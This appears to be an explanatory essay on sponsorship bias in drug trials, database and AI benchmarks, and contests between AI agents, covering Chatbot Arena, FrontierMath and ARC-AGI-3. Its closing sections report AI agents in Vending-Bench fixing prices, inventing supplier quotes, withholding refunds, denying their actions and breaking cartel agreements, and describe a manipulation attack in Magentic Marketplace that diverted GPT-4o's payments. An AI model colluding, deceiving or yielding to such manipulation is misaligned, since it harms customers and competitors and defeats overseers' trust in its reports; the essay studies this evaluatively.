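Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, took a random half of the trials that journals published in 2011 and kept the head-to-head comparisons with at least 100 participants. Companies had funded 182 of the resulting 319 trials of drugs and medical devices, and those 182 included 82% of all the patients. The odds of a favourable result were 2.8 times higher with company funding, and 3.2 times higher in trials designed to show non-inferiority or equivalence.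 Companies got the result they wanted in 55 of the 57 non-inferiority or equivalence trials they ran.

Only 23 of the 182 company-funded trials had two company sponsors, and the sponsors were really on opposite sides in only three of those. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* found a similar pattern in 577 registered trials involving the 15 companies with the most trials. All 15 strongly preferred to be the only company sponsor, and when two companies shared a trial, they typically owned the treatment jointly. So if companies A and B ran the bicycle sale together, they would be doing something drug companies could do but almost never do.

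### The same two drugs under different sponsors

These figures don't prove that paying for a trial changes its result, because a company with a better drug may run more trials of it. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addressed this problem by comparing trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor beat Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

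Paroxetine, another antidepressant, is the clearest example of the method. In trials sponsored by its maker, 47% of patients responded to paroxetine and 31% to placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to placebo, a gap of 2 points. The 14-point difference between the gaps is the apparent effect of sponsorship on the comparison between paroxetine and placebo.

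Oostrom did this for 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. On average, a drug beat the placebo or the weakest drug in the trial by 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the results are spread). Sponsorship by the drug's maker added 0.17 standard deviations, about half of that average advantage. It also raised the drug's chance of being the most effective in its trial by 28 percentage points, from a baseline of 39%.

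The estimated effect of sponsorship was 0.25 of a standard deviation where the funding varied only between companies, compared with 0.16 where at least one of the trials had no company behind it. This difference could easily be due to chance, but Oostrom's explanation is that two company sponsors bias results in opposite directions, whereas a university or government agency has no reason to prefer either drug. If this is right, reports from two competing AI developers should differ from each other more than either differs from a neutral party's.

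For antipsychotics alone, Oostrom's estimate was only 0.09, which could be due to chance. This seems hard to reconcile with the 90% that Heres and colleagues found for some of the same drugs. The sample was smaller, so there could still be a sizeable effect. The two studies also measured different things. Oostrom used the same standard outcome in every trial, so sponsors couldn't pick a flattering one, while Heres and colleagues had physicians rate the sponsors' own summaries. For these drugs, sponsors may have changed the summaries more than they changed the main results.

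### Choosing the contest, hiding results or rigging the design

Sponsors choose comparisons that they expect to win. Oostrom found that companies tended to fund trials of more effective drugs and to test them against weaker competitors. This makes a simple count of wins misleading even if every trial is fair. But it can't explain why olanzapine came out ahead in Lilly's trials and risperidone in Janssen's, because the two companies can't both have had the better drug.

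The sponsors could, however, have chosen different patients or outcomes. Heres and colleagues question the point of a trial about weight gain when everyone already knows that the sponsor's drug causes little and its competitor causes a lot. Oostrom describes a dispute over St John's wort, a herbal remedy for depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, tested the herb and concluded that it didn't work for major depression. Critics replied that the patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest supporters didn't claim it helped such people.

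Selective publication is the best-supported explanation for the reversals. When a drug's maker was involved, a result one standard deviation better made publication about 15 percentage points more likely. Without the maker's involvement, the increase was about 3 points and not clearly different from zero.

It is much harder to say how much of the sponsorship effect this explains. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials, and including them cut the effect by about 20%. But there must be many more. Oostrom's data contained results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials that sponsors registered between 2006 and 2010 and that met the study's criteria. If there were four trials for each one in the data, and the missing ones resembled the 77, including them would cut the effect by about 90%. That calculation counts each unpublished trial 19 times, and Oostrom treats it as a rough estimate.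 Most of the cut beyond 20% depends on assumptions about trials that nobody outside the companies has seen.

The evidence on biased design is weaker. Oostrom compared the trials' length, size and dose, along with the patients' age, sex, dropout rate and initial severity. Together, differences in these would account for only about 4% of the sponsorship effect, but the confidence interval runs from -38% to 45%, so design could still matter a lot. The data also included only the minimum dose, so they would not show the difference between risperidone at 4 to 8 mg and risperidone at 4 to 12 mg, which worried Heres and colleagues most.

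### What happened when medicine tried to fix this

In 2005, a group of leading medical journals began refusing to publish new trials that researchers had not registered before enrolling patients. Sponsors could still withhold a bad result, but outsiders could now see that the trial had existed. This addresses the problem in Dye's model, where readers can't tell whether there is anything to hide.

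According to Oostrom, the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. It was close to zero among registered trials, but only 12% of the sample was registered, and the difference from unregistered trials was of borderline statistical significance. The decline can't all be attributed to registration, because attitudes to transparency were changing at the same time and a 2007 US law required sponsors to report the results of many trials.

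Without enforcement, fewer than half of sponsors' trials complied with that law, according to estimates Oostrom cites. The government had not imposed a single fine as of 2020. Even among registered trials, only about a quarter reported results. If hidden results were the main cause of the sponsorship effect, it is somewhat puzzling that the effect fell so much. Perhaps companies became more careful once they knew that others could see the gaps, but Oostrom's data can't show this.

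Readers could also protect themselves by giving less weight to a sponsor's claims. Some evidence suggests that physicians do discount company-funded trials. But research on how actual prescriptions respond to new results hasn't separated trials by funder, so nobody knows whether doctors discount them enough.

Another remedy was for the government to pay for the comparison. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded CATIE, a large trial of antipsychotics that included both olanzapine and risperidone. Pink Sheet's *CATIE Suggests Zyprexa Useful As Initial Schizophrenia Treatment* (2005) reported that olanzapine was the most effective drug in the trial but also caused more weight gain and metabolic side effects. The efficacy result supported Lilly's position, which shows that a biased source can still be right, but doctors no longer had to rely on Lilly for the evidence. CATIE also reported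 the side effects alongside the benefits, whereas Heres and colleagues had found that some earlier reports lacked information on olanzapine's weight gain.

CATIE didn't end the argument. Critics said that its doses of risperidone and two of olanzapine's other competitors were too low, a complaint also made about company-funded trials. They added that about half of the patients on olanzapine had avoided switching from an earlier drug, compared with 30% of those on one of its competitors, and that switching carries its own risks. Public funding had removed the commercial motive, but the people running the trial still had to choose the doses and the patients. Heres and colleagues thought public funding was unlikely to cover all the trials that schizophrenia treatment needed, and wanted to improve company trials as well.

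### How far the parallel with AI agents goes

Much of this applies to AI agents. An agent's harness and reasoning effort are roughly like a drug's dose, because the investigator has to choose them for both competitors. Company A could claim that its agent "matches" B's under a generous margin, or test the two only on sales that an older version of B's agent had failed. Psychiatric trials also have a problem similar to the one with AI judges, since they usually measure success by an observer's rating on a subjective scale. Oostrom also found larger sponsorship effects for more novel drugs and for drugs with larger markets. That isn't reassuring about AI agents, though flattering trials could be a cause of large sales as well as a result of them.

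In one respect, an unfair setup could do more damage in tests of agents than in drug trials. If Lilly gives patients the wrong dose of risperidone, it distorts the comparison, but the patients on olanzapine do no better. In the bicycle sale, every pound that B's agent fails to get goes to A's agent. A badly configured opponent therefore raises the score of A's agent, so even a report that gave only that score would be misleading.

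The most obvious difference is cost. Oostrom puts the average late-stage clinical trial at $35 million, so a company that ran four and hid three would have spent $105 million on the hidden ones. A few thousand games between agents cost far less, so a rival or a university can more easily repeat A's comparison with the roles swapped, which is the "remake" that Heres and colleagues said was the only real test of a suspected bias. But the low cost also makes it easier for A to run hundreds of versions and publish the best. On balance it probably helps readers, as long as outsiders can get the same models and harnesses.

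Outsiders often can't repeat a comparison of AI agents, or can do so only for a short time. Oostrom could compare trials published decades apart because a drug's molecule doesn't change. AI developers update their models and withdraw old ones, and B's agent may have a new harness by the time anyone reads A's report. Once a developer withdraws a version, nobody else can rerun the comparison. To produce anything like the evidence on Effexor and Prozac, different parties would have to test the same two versions within a few months of each other, while both were still available.

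Bias may also appear when only one side of a comparison has a commercial interest. *Sponsorship bias in the comparative efficacy of psychotherapy and pharmacotherapy* (2017), a meta-analysis of treatments for adult depression, found that company-funded trials seemed to favour drugs slightly over talking therapy, which has no manufacturer to pay for trials. The nearest equivalent for AI may be a contest between agents and human negotiators, in which every developer would like the agents to do well.

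The problems with drug trials may carry over to AI more easily than the remedies. Registration had some force because drug companies wanted to publish in journals that required it, and sales representatives could show those articles to doctors. An AI developer can immediately publish a comparison on its own website, and no compulsory registry exists for agent experiments. Drug regulators also hold evidence that companies haven't published. The reviews behind Oostrom's data drew on regulators' files and freedom-of-information requests, as well as trial registries and the companies themselves. If company A withholds the games it lost, outsiders have no comparable file to request.

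## What does the history of benchmarking show about neutral measurement?

In the 1980s, database vendors claimed whatever speeds suited them. No regulator checked these claims, and some vendors used their licences to stop customers from publishing different results. By the early 1990s, many of the same companies had agreed on standard tests, or benchmarks, and on ways of checking one another's results. This is probably the best evidence that rivals can produce credible comparisons without a neutral party running every test.

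### The licence term that kept results secret

In 1982, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and two colleagues, Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, tested several databases and published the results. Oracle's database was very slow. According to DeWitt's account in *DB Test Pioneer Makes History* (Dyck, 2002), Larry Ellison, who ran Oracle, phoned the chair of DeWitt's department and demanded that the university fire DeWitt, but the university refused.

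Oracle then added a licence term that forbade publishing benchmarks of its databases, according to *Eliminating the Anti-competitive DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (Olsson and Xin, 2021). Other vendors copied this "DeWitt clause". Microsoft's SQL Server licence, quoted in Ozar's *The DeWitt Clause*, requires the company's written approval before a customer discloses any benchmark result. Some researchers got round such terms by calling a product "DBMS-X", and others left the comparison out.

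DeWitt worked for a university and not a vendor, though he wasn't perfectly neutral, since he had built an experimental database of his own. Under a DeWitt clause, a tester's independence doesn't help readers much. Suppose a university tests ten databases and each vendor approves only the results in which its product does well. The published record would be about as biased as if the vendors had written it, even if every figure in it were correct.

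The clause has met some resistance. Princeton CITP's *More on Court Tossing No-Reviews EULA Clause* describes how a New York state court held a similar term in a licence from Network Associates, a software company, unenforceable without explaining why. Databricks, a data company that had used a DeWitt clause itself, dropped it in 2021 and added a term that lets it benchmark and name any competitor that benchmarks Databricks, whatever the competitor's own licence says. But Dicken, in *Transparency in benchmarking*, writes that many cloud vendors still restrict comparative tests. AI developers' terms of use could similarly limit outside tests of agents.

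### How database companies came to check each other

Banning other people's tests didn't make the vendors' own claims believable. In the mid-1980s, many vendors used TP1, an IBM test that simulated cash-machine transactions. It left out the network and users' response time, which inflated the speeds, and nobody supervised how companies ran it. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, recalls that the press and customers put little trust in the results. Vendors were frustrated too because they thought their competitors' claims were ruining everyone's credibility.

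In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 others from universities and industry anonymously published a better test called DebitCredit. It included the network and the users, and required 95% of transactions to finish within a second. Vendors also had to give the price of the whole system, including five years of maintenance. Companies adopted the test but often dropped the requirements that hurt their scores. Even a good test did little to restrain companies as long as each could decide what counted as running it.

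In August 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council, or TPC. It published its first benchmark, TPC-A, the following year. Companies still ran the test on their own systems, but they had to publish a full disclosure report with each result. Rivals read these reports and soon began to complain. The TPC had no procedure for complaints at first, so in 1990 and 1991 it turned a technical board into one that heard challenges to results from anyone. The board investigated, the full council voted, and a result that seriously broke the rules came off the official list. The TPC also adopted rules on advertising and sometimes fined companies that broke them.

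A 1993 dispute exposed another gap. The Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to raise its TPC-A score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written, and Shanley, writing for the TPC, concedes that this defense had some justification. The TPC never ruled on the accusation, but it banned features whose main purpose was to improve a score without helping real customers. Oracle chose not to test its option against the new rule and withdrew all its results by October 1994.

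The TPC also began to require a certified auditor to approve every result before publication. The TPC could already remove a bad result after publication, but by then it had harmed competitors. The TPC therefore came to rely on people other than the competing vendors to check the tests, though not to run them.

Some features of the arrangement made honesty easier. Each vendor ran only its own system, so nobody had to trust Oracle to configure IBM's. Competitors had the expertise to recognise a trick and a reason to report it. Every vendor also stood to lose if customers stopped believing the scores, which had cost it hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

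The TPC was less good at ensuring that the scores measured something useful. Some members that sold servers or database software instead of complete systems wanted a test without the network and the users, much like TP1. Opponents said this would produce artificially high speeds and low prices, but the TPC published the test as TPC-B in 1990. Even on TPC-A, the best score rose from 33 transactions per second to 3,692, an increase that Shanley says was too great to reflect real-world performance. Part of the increase came from vendors learning from one another how to optimize for the test.

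### The same approach with AI chips

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks for the hardware that trains and runs AI models, also lets competitors test their own products. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes the version that measures how fast a system runs a finished model. Companies in its closed division must all use an equivalent model, the same data and the same accuracy target. The open division lets them change the model and the target if they document what they changed, but its results generally can't be compared with each other or with closed ones. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes similar divisions for training speed, with a closed division that also fixes details such as the model's starting values and restricts changes to the training settings.

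Companies run MLPerf's inference tests themselves, but a shared program called LoadGen sends the queries, times the answers and keeps the logs. MLPerf also has tests to detect shortcuts. One replaces the official random seed, in case a company has tuned its system to the official sequence of queries. Another measures whether repeated queries get much faster answers, which would suggest that the system is reusing old answers instead of computing new ones.

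Submissions then go through peer review. In the 2019 round, reviewers found about 40 issues in roughly 180 closed-division results, and MLPerf released only 166 of the results. Some entries had missed the accuracy target or the time limit. These companies knew that competitors would inspect their work, so results that nobody inspects probably have more problems.

Other versions go further. *MLPerf HPC* (2021), which covers scientific computing, lets companies rerun their own systems with a competitor's settings during the review, so a company gains less from finding a good setting its rivals missed. In *MLPerf Mobile Inference Benchmark* (2020), auditors install each company's software on a factory-reset device and accept the company's result only if their own measurement is within 5% of it.

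Entry is voluntary, so companies can still choose where to compete. In the April 2026 round, Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places, but The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) notes that they had used different configurations, models and scenarios. According to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, only Nvidia submitted results for every model, and Google didn't enter its current chip. A buyer can see that Google's chip is missing but can't tell whether it did badly in private tests or the company had other priorities, which is the same ambiguity Dye described. If a company runs the benchmark but doesn't submit its result for review, MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* at least require it to disclose that the result is unverified.

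Audits also take time. In *Database benchmarks*, a 2026 talk, Szárnyas credits the TPC with ending the "benchmark wars" of the 1980s but says the database field has recently shifted to simpler leaderboards that skip the audit and allow quick iterations. (Szárnyas has sat on the board of a council modelled on the TPC, and so may be inclined to value audits.) AI developers release new models every few weeks, so it isn't surprising that leaderboards became popular in AI too.

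### Unequal treatment at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which academics started in 2023, became the best-known AI leaderboard. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a single skill score for each AI. In that model, the chance that one AI beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time, ignoring ties.

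The Arena's operators had no model of their own to promote, but they didn't treat all developers alike. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on 2 million contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Among the versions tested privately between January and March 2025, they counted 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

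To see how much this could help, they submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it could easily be luck, but a developer allowed to discard the lower score would still benefit from it. If the margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score roughly 20 points above their true level. Real variants also differ in quality. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

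The gain in a realistic case is uncertain. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but one passage gives about 100 points from testing 10 versions and another gives about 50 points from testing 20.

Developers also got very different amounts of data. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, while the maximum for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3%. Each contest can supply a developer with a real user's prompt, and Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the total. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. When they raised the share of Arena data from zero to 70%, the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A developer with more of this data could therefore climb the ranking without making its model much better in general.

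The operators had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models and had not told their developers. The official list of retired models had only 47 names.

Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and said they started asking questions because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear too rarely. Cohere stood to benefit from the criticism, but it also had a reason to look for a problem that a more neutral observer might have missed.

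The Arena's operators soon published a reply disputing much of this. They said that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. They also saw no point in publishing scores for models that nobody could use. They pointed out that ArenaHard relies on an AI judge, so the training experiment hadn't measured success with the Arena's human voters. And they said that open models made up 40.9% of the Arena's contests, not under 9% as the paper seemed to imply. This last dispute is mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models that release their weights but not everything else, for a total of 38.6%.

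The reply is partly persuasive, because developers have legitimate reasons to test unfinished models, and new votes after a release should gradually remove the part of a score that came from luck. But new votes can't correct a score earned by a version that voters prefer to the released one. Meta advertised a second-place score for Llama 4 that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that people could download came 32nd when the Arena tested it. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their policy.

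### When the evaluator depends on the developers

Funding is a separate problem from unequal access, but FrontierMath had both. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced this set of very hard maths problems in November 2024. It had commissioned mathematicians to write new problems and kept most of them unpublished so that models couldn't learn the answers during training. Epoch didn't say at the time that OpenAI had paid for the work.

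On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2%. At about the same time, Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known who was funding them, and public complaints followed in January.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch said it was holding back some solutions to check OpenAI's results independently.

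None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer can benefit from a test's answers without training on them. It can score every version of its model as often as it likes, find the settings that solve the most problems and announce the best result. Its rivals don't have the problems, so they have to ask Epoch to run each test.

To its credit, Epoch tested the public version of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. The December figure wasn't necessarily false. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a better harness or a different subset of the problems, and OpenAI's own December chart had also included a lower figure. But Epoch had published a number that its funder can't have liked, which readers could appreciate only because they now knew who the funder was.

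An evaluator can also depend on developers as customers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, a blog post for the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference, criticises companies that sell training data to AI developers and also rank their models. Its main example is Scale AI, which runs the SEAL leaderboards and whose customers include OpenAI and Cohere. A company with private rankings can hire experts to judge the answers, and keeping the questions secret makes it harder for developers to train on them. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions happen to suit the company's clients.

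The post describes a second risk that requires no bad intent. Experts who write a model's training examples and later judge its answers may prefer answers that resemble their own. To simulate this, the researchers had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stand in for the experts at two rival companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models' answers to about 800 questions. GPT-4o narrowly favored the model trained on its own answers, preferring it 50.7% of the time, but Claude preferred that same model only 39.1% of the time.

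The simulation shows why a company's good faith isn't a complete defence, but it is weak evidence about human experts, since AI judges tend to favour familiar text anyway, and it doesn't show that Scale AI's rankings are biased. The post suggests that evaluators publish a statement of their financial ties to developers and consider internal barriers like those between departments of a financial firm. The contract behind FrontierMath would have prevented such a statement until OpenAI agreed to it.

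### One model, one day, two scores

A host with no obvious reason to favour a developer still has to choose a harness, and that choice can change the score a lot. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules an agent has to work out for itself. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is designed not to favour any provider, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses context-management features that OpenAI designed. Such features control what a model keeps in view when the record of its earlier steps gets too long to handle in full.

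The 37-point gap is more than twice the median spread that *Coding Agents Have Converged* found between harnesses on SWE-bench. The gap also appeared on a single day, so it doesn't reflect any improvement in the model.

Both choices are defensible. A common harness makes it easier to compare models because developers don't get credit for better supporting software. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure for this reason. But people who buy an agent get the supporting software too, and a common harness may leave out something that a particular model needs to work well. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the test fits the 99.9% score but not the 62.7%. If ARC Prize had published only one score, its choice could have shifted the apparent result by 37 percentage points without any error or deliberate bias. It published both and explained the difference, so readers can use the score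 that suits their purpose.

### When the test includes an opponent

An agent's score in a negotiation can change whenever its opponents do, whereas a database's speed doesn't depend on which other databases took the test. If Oracle's system handles 1,000 transactions a second, it will still do so after IBM releases a faster one.

In the earlier bicycle sale, the two sides have a gain of £200 to divide. Company A's agent demands £150 and walks away if refused. Company B's agent always proposes an even split. Some opponents accept any offer, and the rest refuse anything below £100. A's agent earns £150 from each opponent who accepts any offer and nothing from the others, while B's agent earns £100 from everyone. If 80% of opponents accept any offer, A's agent averages £120 and comes first. If 50% do, it averages £75 and comes second. The order changes when the share falls below two-thirds,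 even though the bicycle, the price limits and both agents stay the same.

A host could therefore publish every detail of the sale, keep it fixed for years and still determine the winner by choosing the opponents. It also has to decide which version of each opponent to use and how often each pair meets. The Arena's operators already made such decisions when they retired some models and showed others more often.

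The Arena's statistical method, Bradley–Terry, can't fully solve this. It adjusts for how strong the opponents were, but it assigns each competitor a single number for strength. This implies that if X is likely to beat Y and Y is likely to beat Z, X is also likely to beat Z. Negotiating agents may not fit on a single scale. In the example, A's agent does better than B's against opponents that give in and worse against those that don't, so no single number can describe both results.

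The number of possible harness combinations also grows quickly. If five developers each enter one agent, there are 10 pairs, or 20 contests if each pair also swaps the roles of buyer and seller. If each model is tested with both a standard harness and its developer's own, each pair has four harness combinations, which brings the total to 80 contests. Readers therefore learn very little from a report of one contest.

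Much of what the TPC and MLPerf do should also work for agents. Developers could publish full disclosure reports, accept an audit before publication and let rivals challenge the results. A shared program could pass offers between the agents and record them, as LoadGen does with queries. However, LoadGen can send every system the same queries because a query doesn't depend on the previous answer. In a negotiation, each offer depends on the last one, so two buyers that start with the same seller may soon be in quite different conversations.

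Keeping each company in charge of its own product would also be harder. A database vendor can produce a TPC result alone, but in the bicycle sale, company A needs company B's agent. Either B has to take part, or A configures B's agent itself and may do it badly, even if it discloses every setting.

Finally, the companies would have to agree on what to measure. Database vendors all benefited from a believable measure of speed, even when they argued about the details. AI developers could perhaps agree on a test of which agent gets the better price. They have much less reason to want a test for price-fixing, which could embarrass them all. A council made up only of developers might never choose to test for price-fixing, even if it ran its chosen tests fairly.

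## What have experiments between different developers' agents found, and who ran them?

Developers, a start-up and several university groups have run markets or contests between AI agents. The argument for a neutral third party gives readers the most reason to doubt the experiments that developers ran themselves. One of the most careful of those included no rival's agents, so the problem of how to treat them did not arise.

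### A market with one company's agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real experiment similar to the bicycle sale. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings on the company's Slack, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade, at what price and in what negotiating style. After that, nobody could intervene, and the agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking back.

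Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in and exchanged the goods. The employees didn't know which market was real or how the four differed until they had answered a survey.

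People did better with Opus. In the mixed markets, Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are sizeable, since the median item sold for $12. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was, with the same human buyer and seller.

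The size of the advantage depends on the measure. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. When the same item was compared, the buyer's model made a difference of only $2.45. The first gap is presumably larger because the two groups of deals involved different items. Anthropic reports both figures and warns that even the smaller estimates could be too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

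The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. But with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate tendency to notice.

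Telling an agent to bargain hard made no detectable difference either. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. The earlier evidence on prompts suggests this result won't hold everywhere.

Much of the design guards against bias. Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, blinded the participants, ran each kind of market twice and published results that weren't statistically significant. But it sells both models and would presumably like customers to think that the more expensive one gets better prices. I trust the finding on user satisfaction least, because although 46% said they would pay for such a service, all the users worked for Anthropic, which might sell it.

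Only Claude models took part in Project Deal, so it doesn't show how Claude would fare against an OpenAI or Google agent, or whether two Claude agents reach agreement more easily because they come from the same developer. That second possibility should be taken seriously because groups of a single model looked more robust than they were in the pool game described in the first section. The gap between a company's largest and smallest models is also weak evidence of the gap between two companies' best models.

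### When Microsoft and Google included rivals

Microsoft tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, among others, in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market it released in November 2025 with researchers from Arizona State University. Agents acting for customers look for a restaurant or a contractor, and agents acting for businesses send them proposals. Customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

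The researchers also let some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack, while OpenAI's GPT-4o sent all its payments to the manipulator under the strongest attacks. Microsoft owned a large share of OpenAI and sold access to its models, so a better result for GPT-4o would have suited Microsoft better. But Microsoft also sells other developers' models through its cloud, which makes its interest less clear than company A's in the bicycle sale.

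Google had a more direct stake in Game Arena, which Google DeepMind opened in August 2025 with Kaggle, a competition website that Google owns. It began with a chess knockout between eight models, two each from Google and OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came third.

Google therefore lost a contest that it hosted. The loss would have been hard to hide, because Google had announced the event in advance and the games were public. Chess also leaves a host little discretion over scoring, although Google still chose the game, the harness and the entrants. But a chess player can't lie to a supplier or fix a price, so the tournament couldn't have revealed the kinds of behaviour that might embarrass every developer.

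### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, has tested for that behaviour. Its *Vending-Bench 2* describes a solo test in which an agent starts with $500, runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and is scored on its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location, and according to TechFeed they can email one another, trade goods and send money. In the July 2026 round, the agents knew that their competitors were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran which machine.

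The instructions tell each agent to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its balance. This makes misconduct harder to interpret, because a model might reasonably read the instructions as a request for ruthlessness or the whole exercise as a game. But all the agents get the same goal, so the instructions can't by themselves explain why some models cheat more than others.

The first 2026 round to attract much attention involved Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the model organised a price-fixing cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals that badly needed stock. Claude World reports that one of the three competitors Opus 4.6 recruited into the cartel was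 an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5.

In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena than Claude Opus 4.7. Andon found that Opus 4.7 invented competing quotes to get lower prices from suppliers and paid none of the refunds that customers requested. GPT-5.5 quoted real prices and refunded everyone, but Andon also noted that it had taken part in price cartels.

Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better but lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It still fixed prices, though less often, and Andon found none of the deception it had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 also sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and in the Arena it kept its Coke price well above competitors' even after sales stopped.

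These results surprised Andon Labs, so it reran the solo test at different levels of reasoning effort. Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" than at "Max", probably because long reasoning filled its memory and forced it to summarise its notes more often. The rerun was useful, and Andon disclosed it. But an evaluator that looks for a better setting only when a score seems too low can slightly bias its results towards the models it expected to do well.

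In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished last of three, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that, across five games, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal in one game, but later in that game considered passing it off as "market stabilization".

Andon cautioned that five games were few. In its other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

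### Broken agreements and a misplaced score

In the July round, Claude Opus 5 competed against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64, but it could expect to take most of the sales because customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. Libero's *Cosa succede se l'IA prende il controllo di un'attività commerciale* reports that Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

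Opus 5 then proposed its own minimum prices while quietly cutting prices on its most profitable products. Sol refused the offer and reported Opus 5 to the simulation's management. Opus 5 also promised Kimi K3 not to lower its water price again that year. Twelve days later Sol, which wasn't part of that agreement, cut its prices, and Opus 5 lowered its water price from $2.45 to $2.29.

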